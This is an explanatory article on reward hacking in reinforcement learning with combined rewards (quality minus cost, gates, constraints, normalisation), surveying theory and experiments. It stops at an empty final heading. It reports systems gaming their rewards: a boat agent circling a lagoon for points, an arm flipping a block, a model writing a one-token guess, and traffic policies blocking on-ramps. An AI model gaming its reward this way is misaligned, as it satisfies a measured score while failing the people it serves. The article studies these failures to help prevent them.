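# Specification gaming in policies trained on combined rewards

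## Background: rewards, proxies and combined objectives

Specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a stated reward but fails to achieve the reward's intended aim. The term is used in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. That score often combines several aims. A language model may earn a point for a correct answer and lose a fraction of a point for a long one. A robot may earn a little for reaching an object and more for lifting it. Points from one aim can then make up for failure at another, so the system can score highly in ways that a single-aim reward would not allow.

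### How a reward changes a policy

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. In a situation *s*, the policy gives each possible action *a* a probability, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and the system draws its action from those probabilities. The environment, or a scoring program written by the designers, then returns a number called the reward. The rewards from one whole attempt add up to the return. Because chance affects both the policy's choices and the world's responses, training aims to maximize the expected return $J(\pi)$, which is the average over all the attempts the policy might make. OpenAI's introductory tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* describes the central problem of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$. That problem does not include any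 aim that the designers leave out of the reward.

Language models fit a simpler version of this scheme. The prompt is the situation and the whole response counts as a single action, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the expected return is the average score of the model's responses.

Nobody can compute the best policy of a large network directly. Training moves towards it in small steps: the system tries some actions, a program scores them, and the algorithm shifts θ so that the better actions become more likely. The policy gradient gives the direction of the shift:

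$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The left side is the direction in parameter space along which the expected return rises fastest. On the right, the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the action taken at step *t* more probable. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better that action did than the policy's average in the same situation. A positive advantage raises the action's probability, and a negative one lowers it. In practice the algorithm estimates the expectation from sampled attempts, so it doesn't directly reinforce an excellent action that the policy never tries.

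The advantage needs an estimate of the average, and older methods train a second network to supply one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without it. For each question the model writes a group of answers (64 in that work), and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

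This is the group-normalised advantage. Take four answers to one question, of which only the first is right, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. (Some implementations divide by *n* − 1 when they compute the standard deviation, which turns these figures into 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things on which the quality of the estimate depends.)

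Now suppose that all four answers are right and the first is slightly shorter, so that the rewards are 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. The advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. Because of the division by the standard deviation, saving a few words earns the same advantage as solving the problem. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the first group yields advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, and the second 0.0075 and −0.0025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that this corrects a bias towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, but warns that it may also weaken the learning signal from hard questions on which a single sample succeeds.

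### Proxies, and two classic failures

The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy is the measurable reward that training uses instead. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal definition from earlier work, in which a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises its expected value while lowering that of the true reward.

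OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and drove the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Circling earned more than any ordinary completion of the course could, so a better optimiser would have gained nothing by going back to racing.

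*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such failures from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the second case, in which a robot arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward rose with the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The agent learned to turn the block upside down, which also raises that face and is much easier than stacking. The survey's fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one, and a designer could easily forget one of these conditions.

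In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm on a reward with several parts: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least three centimetres off the table, and 1.00 for a finished stack. They attributed the arm's flipping of the brick to a grasping component calculated from the wrong point on the brick. They also reported an agent that held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. This second failure can occur even when each part of the reward is sound, because the combination can make the last step of the task unattractive.

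Krakovna and colleagues point out that, for someone testing learning algorithms, flipping the block is a success because the algorithm found a new way to earn the specified reward. The fault lies in the design of the reward. They add that a stronger algorithm may end up further from the intended behaviour than a weaker one, because it can find an intricate loophole that the weaker one would miss.

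### Why designers combine rewards

A designer might prefer to reward only the finished task to avoid these hazards. Popov and colleagues also tried this, giving a single point for a completed stack, but the arm made no progress because random movement almost never produces a stack. Adding a reward for grasping let the arm slowly learn to grasp. Adding another for reaching sped this up, but learning then stalled at the grasp. The arm learned the whole task from scratch only when they added terms that increased smoothly with closeness to the goal. Intermediate rewards of this kind are called shaping rewards.

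Designers of language models combine rewards for a different reason, which is that they actually want several things at once. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists efficiency, safety and coherence among the qualities that users expect besides accuracy. In programming tasks, unit tests check that the code works and a second signal rewards code that runs fast. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes an agent whose reward has five components, each targeting a particular failure: correctness, grounding, cost, redundancy and the validity of its actions. However, the update rule needs one advantage for each response, so designers must combine the components into a single number at some point. Li and colleagues call that step an engineering choice, which teams tune for each project on the assumption that some setting will work.

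### Four forms of combination

The simplest composite reward is a weighted sum of components $r_k$ with fixed weights $w_k$:

$$R = \sum_k w_k \, r_k$$

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this linear scalarisation and requires positive weights that add up to one, though multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Each component of such a sum adds to the total independently of the others. Li and colleagues give an example in which a small language model had to find the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. One reward gave a point for the correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens, the word fragments in which such models write. After training on correctness alone, the model reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. After training on the sum, it wrote only "1", using eight tokens. Both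 responses score one point under the sum.

A hard constraint sets a limit where the weighted sum sets a price. The policy maximises its main return subject to an upper bound *d* on expected cost:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) argues that for many applications it is more convenient to specify a reward and some constraints than to express all the desired behaviour through the reward. Its motivating example is a robot that works near people. With a constraint on injuries, the designer no longer has to decide how much extra output would offset one injury. But the limit *d* applies to the average, so a policy can exceed it in some cases if it stays far enough below it in others, and it gets no extra reward for reducing the average further below *d*. Constraints also overlap with combined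 rewards. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) enforces its limit by subtracting a multiple of the constrained quantity from the reward and adjusting that multiple during training.

With a gate, a secondary component counts only once the main one has reached a threshold *t*:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_1 + w_2 \, r_2 & \text{if } r_1 \ge t \\ r_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If both weights are one and the gate's threshold is a correct answer, the eight-token guess in the remainder problem earns nothing and the long correct solution earns one point. A short correct solution would earn two, so the gated reward still favors brevity, but only in correct answers.

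The last form leaves the components as they are and changes the advantage. Each component is put on a common scale within the group before the algorithm adds them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, gives one reason for normalising each component separately. If the algorithm normalises only the sum, components with a large spread can dominate the result, regardless of what the designer intended the weights to do. Liu and colleagues give another reason. Suppose a group has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. In one case the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one; in another the first still earns neither and the second earns both. Ordinary group normalisation gives −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. Separate normalisation gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the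 first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so a response that earns both rewards is reinforced more strongly. Their full method then rescales the total across the training batch to stop it from growing with the number of components. A drawback of separate normalisation is that a component whose values hardly differ within a group gets the same spread as one whose values differ a great deal, so trivial savings can weigh as much as real gains in quality.

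### A running example: quality minus cost

Consider a system that answers questions and pays for the effort it spends. It can reply at once with a cheap model or pass the question to an expensive one, and it can also decline to answer. Let *q* be the score of the answer, from 0 for wrong to 1 for right, and let *c* be what the system spent. Its reward is

$$R = q - w c$$

Here *q* is the quality term and *wc* the cost term. The cost weight *w* sets how much quality one unit of cost is worth. If the designers count cost in cents and set *w* to 0.02, spending 50 cents cancels the value of a correct answer. Suppose the cheap model costs one cent and is right 60 percent of the time, while the expensive one costs ten cents and is right 90 percent of the time. The expected rewards are 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 for the cheap model and 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 for the expensive one, and declining earns zero.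 The expensive model is therefore the best choice at this weight, but with a large enough *w* the cheap model would score higher than the expensive one.

Both terms are proxies. The score *q* comes from a grader that may pass a bad answer, and the weight *w* is a guess at how much quality the designers would give up to save a cent. A policy trained on this reward can overspend on effort that raises the measured score without helping the person who asked. It can also do too little, giving a quick guess or declining to answer, and be rewarded for the cost it saves.

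## When raising a proxy lowers the true objective

A policy that maximises *q* − *wc* in the running example could leave the people who ask the questions worse off. Several groups have studied this risk for any proxy and any true objective. Their conclusions depend heavily on what they count as failure. Some count every disagreement between the proxy and the true objective, while others count only a policy that does worse than one the designers already had.

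### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two rewards with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$, and a set of policies. The rewards are hackable on that set if it contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if the set of policies contains a pair where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true objective. If the set contains no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable. The definition makes no assumption about how training moves from one policy to another, because current training methods are too unpredictable to support one.

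One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns one proxy point and one true point, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns no proxy points and two true points. Switching from the second plan to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable, provided the robot either cleans a room completely or leaves it alone. A plan that cleans more of the rewarded rooms gains at least one true point from them and loses at most one by skipping the kitchen, so its true score is never lower.

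The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. One policy might clean the attic half the time and otherwise do nothing, which earns 0.5 under both rewards. Another might always clean only the kitchen, which earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if raising the return on one never lowers the return on the other. They proved that, on the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if the two rewards rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same return. An unhackable proxy is therefore either equivalent to the true objective or useless for training.

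The reason lies in how expected return depends on behaviour. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the visit count of a situation and action: the expected number of times that policy π takes action *a* in situation *s*, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a) \, F^\pi(s,a)$$

The return is linear in the visit counts, so with those counts as coordinates, each policy is a point and each reward is a direction in which its return rises. A policy that gives every action some probability can change slightly in any direction that the environment allows. Unless the two rewards point in exactly the same direction, one of those small changes raises the first return and lowers the second. In the house, a robot that sometimes cleans each room could clean the attic one percentage point more often and the kitchen two points less often. This would raise the proxy by 0.01 and lower the true return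 by 0.01, however often the robot cleaned each room before.

The theorem holds for any set with some volume in the space of policies, so it still applies when we consider only policies within a small margin of the best proxy return, or only nearly deterministic ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derived the same theorem by comparing the gradients of the two expected returns, an argument that works even where returns are not linear.

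For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that for any reward there is another that is unhackable with respect to it, informative, and not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The result is of little help for neural networks, because training can adjust their output probabilities by any small amount.

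### What the definition leaves out

Any reversal, however small, makes a pair of rewards hackable. A proxy that reverses the ranking of two policies whose true returns differ by a millionth of a point falls into the same class as one that leads to disaster. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true returns differ by less than some ε, or weighting each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return. These are mostly harmless because training on the proxy would rarely find them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change instead.

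*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability with a tolerance ε, for errors in a learned model of the environment rather than in the reward. Two such models count as exploitable only if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin above ε. No such pair exists when the errors are small enough and the planning horizon is short enough. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety in practice.

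A reversal also doesn't show whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that a suboptimal policy can still be beneficial, and proposes the value of deploying no agent as the line between benefit and harm. By that standard, a question-answering system that declines every question is roughly neutral, because it fails completely at its task but leaves users about where they would have been without it.

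*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a simpler signal to monitor a training run: the proxy rises between two checkpoints while an independent measure of task performance falls. This signal misses exploits that were present from the start and those that raise the proxy without changing quality. The paper also distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true return among all possible policies from the gap an optimiser actually encounters, since maximising the proxy does not generally maximise the gap. So even if a proxy is hackable, meaning that some change in policy would raise it while lowering the true return, training may not make that change.

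### Omitted aims and shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimizing a proxy is certain to lower the true objective. In its model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people's utility *U* rises with every one of them. A constraint function *C*, which must stay at or below zero, also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

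"Consequences of Misaligned AI" considers a robot that keeps changing the state of the world to increase a proxy reward, which omits some of the attributes people value. Its first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase its reward, so the state would not yet be final.

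An omitted attribute at its minimum may be tolerable, so the second theorem asks when utility itself must collapse. For any chosen level *u*, optimisation eventually pushes utility to *u* or below, provided that the omitted attributes can sink far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is closed and bounded for all *u*. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the typical cause: the more of an attribute there already is, the less people gain from spending further resources on it. (The sufficient condition that they prove also requires utility and resource use to be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and each unit of an attribute to use at least some minimum of the resource.)

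"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Setting each attribute to 5 gives the highest possible utility, 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy is highest when those two are about 7.1 and the others are zero. Compared with setting every attribute to 5, this raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers utility from 20 to 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility first rose, then levelled off and eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

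A cost term fits part of this model, with money saved as one attribute and a clear explanation as another, which users value but the grader ignores. The two compete because each sentence of explanation costs money to generate. If an explanation does nothing for an answer's score, cutting it raises the reward, as in the first theorem. Under a reward for correctness alone, the policy would gain nothing by cutting it. Adding a cost term can therefore lead the policy to drop qualities it would otherwise have kept, if the reward doesn't include them.

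The second theorem fits less well. It requires that omitted attributes can fall very low, but the amount of explanation in an answer cannot fall below zero. Savings cannot exceed the full cost of answering either. The loss per question is therefore limited, although the maximum loss may still make the system worthless. A pass-or-fail score also violates the assumption that the proxy rises with every improvement in the attributes it covers. Finally, the model covers only omissions, so neither theorem applies if a reward includes everything that people value but puts the wrong weight on cost.

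Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in utility, but it is hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. In the second, people revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most to them in the current state. Utility then rises near that state if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. Without the assumption about waste, switching the robot off at once gives the best worst-case outcome. Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. These are proofs about an idealised robot, and the paper does not test them on a trained system.

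### Goodhart's law as geometry

The rise and fall in the recommender example is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern with the same visit counts that underlie the theorem on hackable pairs.

Suppose a system receives equal numbers of hard and routine questions. It sends a share *x* of the hard ones to an expensive model and answers a share *y* of the routine ones without checking a source. Sending a hard question to the expensive model adds two points to both the proxy reward and the true reward. Skipping a check adds one point to the proxy reward, because it saves money and the grader misses the resulting errors, but subtracts one from the true reward. For one question of each kind, the proxy return is 2*x* + *y* and the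 true return is 2*x* − *y*.

All possible policies form a square, with *x* and *y* each between 0 and 1. Suppose training starts at *x* = *y* = 0.2 and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. It first raises both shares, *x* twice as quickly as *y*, until it reaches the edge of the square at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.6. This raises the true return from 0.2 to 1.4. Since *x* cannot rise further, training then raises *y* alone until both shares equal 1. This last stretch raises the proxy return from 2.6 to its maximum of 3 but lowers the true return from 1.4 to 1.

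In larger problems the square becomes a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions whose corners are deterministic policies. The angle between the two rewards, counting only directions in which visit counts can change, measures how far they disagree. If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts in the interior, the true return rises at first. Each time the path meets a face of the polytope it has to bend, and the true return may fall after a bend. The proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks from one segment to the next (from 2.24 to 1 in the example), which is why the risk of lowering the true return grows as training goes on.

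This picture leads to a rule for stopping early. The designers supply an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward. Training stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1}) - \tilde J(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta) \, \lVert \tilde R \rVert$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance in visit counts, and $\lVert \tilde R \rVert$ is the proxy's length along the directions open to the policy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy gains $\cos\varphi \, \lVert \tilde R \rVert$ per unit of distance. The inequality holds exactly when φ exceeds 90° − θ, which is when the step would lower some true reward within the permitted angle θ of the proxy. In the example, θ is 53 degrees and the threshold is 1.79. The first segment gains 2.24 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues.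 The second gains 1, which is below it, so training stops at the peak.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the drop in true return is in small artificial environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, trees, and random decision problems with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points. The drops were milder for agents that gave little weight to future rewards. Because the rewards were drawn at random, the percentage does not estimate how often a designer's carefully chosen proxy would fail.

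The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the kind and size of environment. It stops as soon as any true reward compatible with θ would fall, even though most of the others would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The rule also needs estimates of the visit counts, which take a lot of computation and are noisy in large environments, and it doesn't guarantee that a drop will be avoided if the real angle exceeds θ. Its designers recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

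Other work studies Goodhart's law through the statistics of errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often extreme errors occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the relationship between goal and error matters too. In one case it constructs, the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, so maximising the measure minimises the goal. These results concern extremes, so they bear less directly on a reward made of a correctness point and a limited saving, where errors cannot grow indefinitely.

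### Correlated proxies and a reference policy

Knowing that a proxy is hackable, or that the true return has fallen from its peak, is not enough to tell whether training was worthwhile. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the trained policy with an existing reference policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if its correlation *r* with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves a lower true return than the reference policy.

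The definition's first part requires the proxy to correlate with the true objective under the reference policy. This excludes rewards unrelated to the objective, but it allows the proxy to be very wrong in situations that the reference policy rarely or never reaches. In one simulation, a few autonomous cars influenced traffic among human drivers, and average speed was the proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under normal driving. The trained policy blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

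Whether a trained policy counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy it is compared with. In the two-question example, training on the proxy ends with a true return of 1. The starting policy has a true return of 0.2, so with that as the reference, the trained policy is not reward hacking, even though its return fell from its peak. A reference that sends 90 percent of hard questions to the expensive model and skips 10 percent of the checks has a true return of 1.7, so by that comparison the same trained policy is reward hacking. The correlation between the rewards is 0.60 under the first reference and 0.91 under the second, so a high correlation does not by itself make a proxy safe to maximise.

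A remedy follows from the definition: keep the trained policy close to the reference, where the correlation holds. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the visit counts of a policy, scaled to add up to one, and write Δ for the difference in normalised return between the trained policy and the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde J}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

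Here σ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ², the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}} - 1$ over the trained policy's visits, measures how far those visits have moved from the reference. The bound can be understood by splitting the standardised proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an unrelated remainder. Moving away from the reference can inflate the remainder, but by no more than the square-root term. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. Training therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². The bound holds only if the trained policy stays within situations and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits.

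Language models are usually trained with a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that small changes in these probabilities can add up over a long task. In their blood-glucose simulation, the proxy prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on how often each policy visits each situation measures this drift directly. Laidlaw and colleagues also prefer χ² to KL because it penalises unfamiliar behaviour more heavily. If a policy visits a situation 100 times as often as the reference does, each visit adds about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) to the KL divergence and about 100 to the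 χ² divergence. For a chatbot that gives a single response, penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters.

They compared these penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, and higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
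|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

In every environment, training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy, while training with the χ² penalty on visits did better. In traffic and glucose control, the penalty achieved more than 80 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 11 percent. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a learned model, larger and more robust than the proxy.

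These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because each comes from the best of several penalty strengths. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the original method uses the true reward to choose this setting, which designers cannot do when that reward is unknown. They also found that its policies still visited some situations the reference policy had never seen, where the bound gives no protection. The method estimates the divergence with a second neural network, which had been trained too little, and training it longer markedly reduced these visits. Their own method trains the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It achieved better worst-case returns while remaining competitive on the true reward.

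All these penalties assume a reference policy worth staying close to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses the case where no high-performing reference policy exists, and corrects the reward itself using human preferences. A cautious reference policy creates another problem when a reward includes cost. If the reference policy already declines most questions, a penalty for departing from it discourages the trained policy from answering them.

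### Rewards with several components

The theorem on hackable pairs applies to a combined reward as it does to any other. A weighted sum and a gate each assign one number to every situation and action, so expected return is still linear in the visit counts. A hard constraint removes some policies from consideration but normally leaves a set with volume, on which the theorem still holds. But normalising each component within a group of responses makes the value of a response depend on which other responses the policy produced, so there is no fixed reward to which the theorem could apply directly.

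Adding components to a reward can repair an omission, but one remaining gap is enough to cause failure. Liu, Sun and Zheng list the proxy and true rewards for the traffic and pandemic simulations, all of which are weighted sums. The traffic proxy combines speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward replaces speed with commuting time and keeps the same weights. The pandemic proxy combines infections, the level of restrictions and the smoothness of policy changes, with weights of 10, 0.1 and 0.01. The true reward adds political cost, with a weight of 10. That omission may explain why staying near the reference policy helped so little in the pandemic simulation, because the penalty for moving away from that policy limits the damage from a missing component but gives no information about how to improve on it.

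A proxy can also correlate well with the true reward overall when one of its components is bad. In the two-question example, the point for skipping a check is the exact opposite of its true value, but the total proxy still has a correlation of 0.91 with the true reward under the better reference policy. This is because most of the variation under that policy comes from the hard questions, on which the two rewards agree. Designers who check only the total would miss the problem until training had no more to gain from the hard questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute many cases of reward hacking to a similar misjudgement, in which people underestimate how much small rewards, or rewards for several objectives, add up over a long task.

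None of these experiments varies the number of reward components while holding the task fixed, so they cannot show whether combined rewards fail more often than single ones. The ranking of policies also doesn't determine how training will go. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies a harmful error that can occur even when the best output has the highest proxy reward. Training can stall near a poor output that earns more than the policy's current average but less than the best output. For example, if the policy's usual answers are wrong and use many resources, a wrong answer that uses fewer can score above them but below the best response.

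## What a weighted sum of quality and cost asks for

Suppose training finds the policy with the highest reward under *q* − *wc*, and that the score *q* and the cost *c* are both accurate. The policy's behaviour then depends only on *w* and on each option's quality and cost. That behaviour may still surprise the designers, because the formula expresses a narrower preference than it seems to.

### The weight as an exchange rate

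*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* compares weights to market prices. In its example, a mining company extracts several minerals. Each weight is the price per kilo of one mineral, and the weighted sum is the money earned. Under *q* − *wc*, the weight *w* converts spending into quality, so extra spending is worthwhile exactly when it raises expected quality by more than *w* per unit spent. In the running example, the expensive model adds 0.30 to expected quality for nine more cents, so it is the better choice when *w* is below about 0.033 for each cent spent.

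Designers often set such numbers without working out the trade-offs they imply. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows how to recover these trade-offs by finding the chance of success at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, a drive that ends in a crash halfway earns −10, and staying parked earns −5. Driving and parking are equally good when the probability *p* of success satisfies 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = −5, which gives *p* = 0.25. Although none of the three rewards looks absurd by itself, the best policy would drive even if it crashed almost three times for every successful trip.

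### Options that no weight selects

Now let the system choose among three levels of effort. The last four columns give the reward *q* − *wc* at different weights.

| Effort | Quality | Cost | *w* = 0.30 | *w* = 0.44 | *w* = 0.45 | *w* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.470 | 0.456 | 0.455 | 0.440 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.430 | 0.425 | 0.350 |
| Full | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.450 | 0.300 |

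Medium effort never has the highest reward. It beats guessing only if *w* is below 0.15/0.4 = 0.375, and it beats full effort only if *w* is above 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so no value of *w* meets both conditions. When *w* rises past 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, the best choice switches from full effort to guessing, and quality falls from 0.90 to 0.50 while cost falls from 1.0 to 0.1.

Yet medium effort is a reasonable option. It gives better quality than a guess and has a lower cost than full effort, so neither alternative beats it on both. An option is on the Pareto front if no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three options are on the front, but a weighted sum can select only part of it. On a graph of quality against cost, options with equal reward lie on a straight line with slope *w*, and maximising the reward means moving this line up to the highest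 position where it still touches an option. That option must lie on the upper edge of the convex hull, the shape that a rubber band stretched around all the points would form. At a cost of 0.5, the edge from guessing to full effort passes through a quality of 0.678, and medium effort lies just below it at 0.65. If medium effort had a quality of 0.70, it would be the best choice for every *w* between 0.4 and 0.5.

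*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examined the use of weighted sums to trace out a Pareto front. *CRAFT* (2026), which searches for prompts that balance task score against token cost, cites that paper for the result that no weight recovers the non-convex parts of the front. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that, in a small test environment, learning with 11 different weight settings still missed the solutions in those parts.

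Designers who prefer medium effort therefore cannot express that preference with *q* − *wc*, whatever the value of *w*. They could cap the cost instead, or use a nonlinear formula. One such formula, the Tchebycheff function, selects the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. If the ideal is a quality of 0.90 at a cost of 0.1, and a unit of cost counts as half a point of quality, the largest shortfalls are 0.40 for guessing, 0.25 for medium effort and 0.45 for full effort, so the function selects medium effort. However, rewards from successive steps no longer add up to the quantity being maximised, which rules out many standard training methods. In the experiment with 11 weight settings, this function also left large gaps in the front. An algorithm that keeps a whole set of trade-offs, rather than a single number, found most of the solutions.

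### Randomised policies

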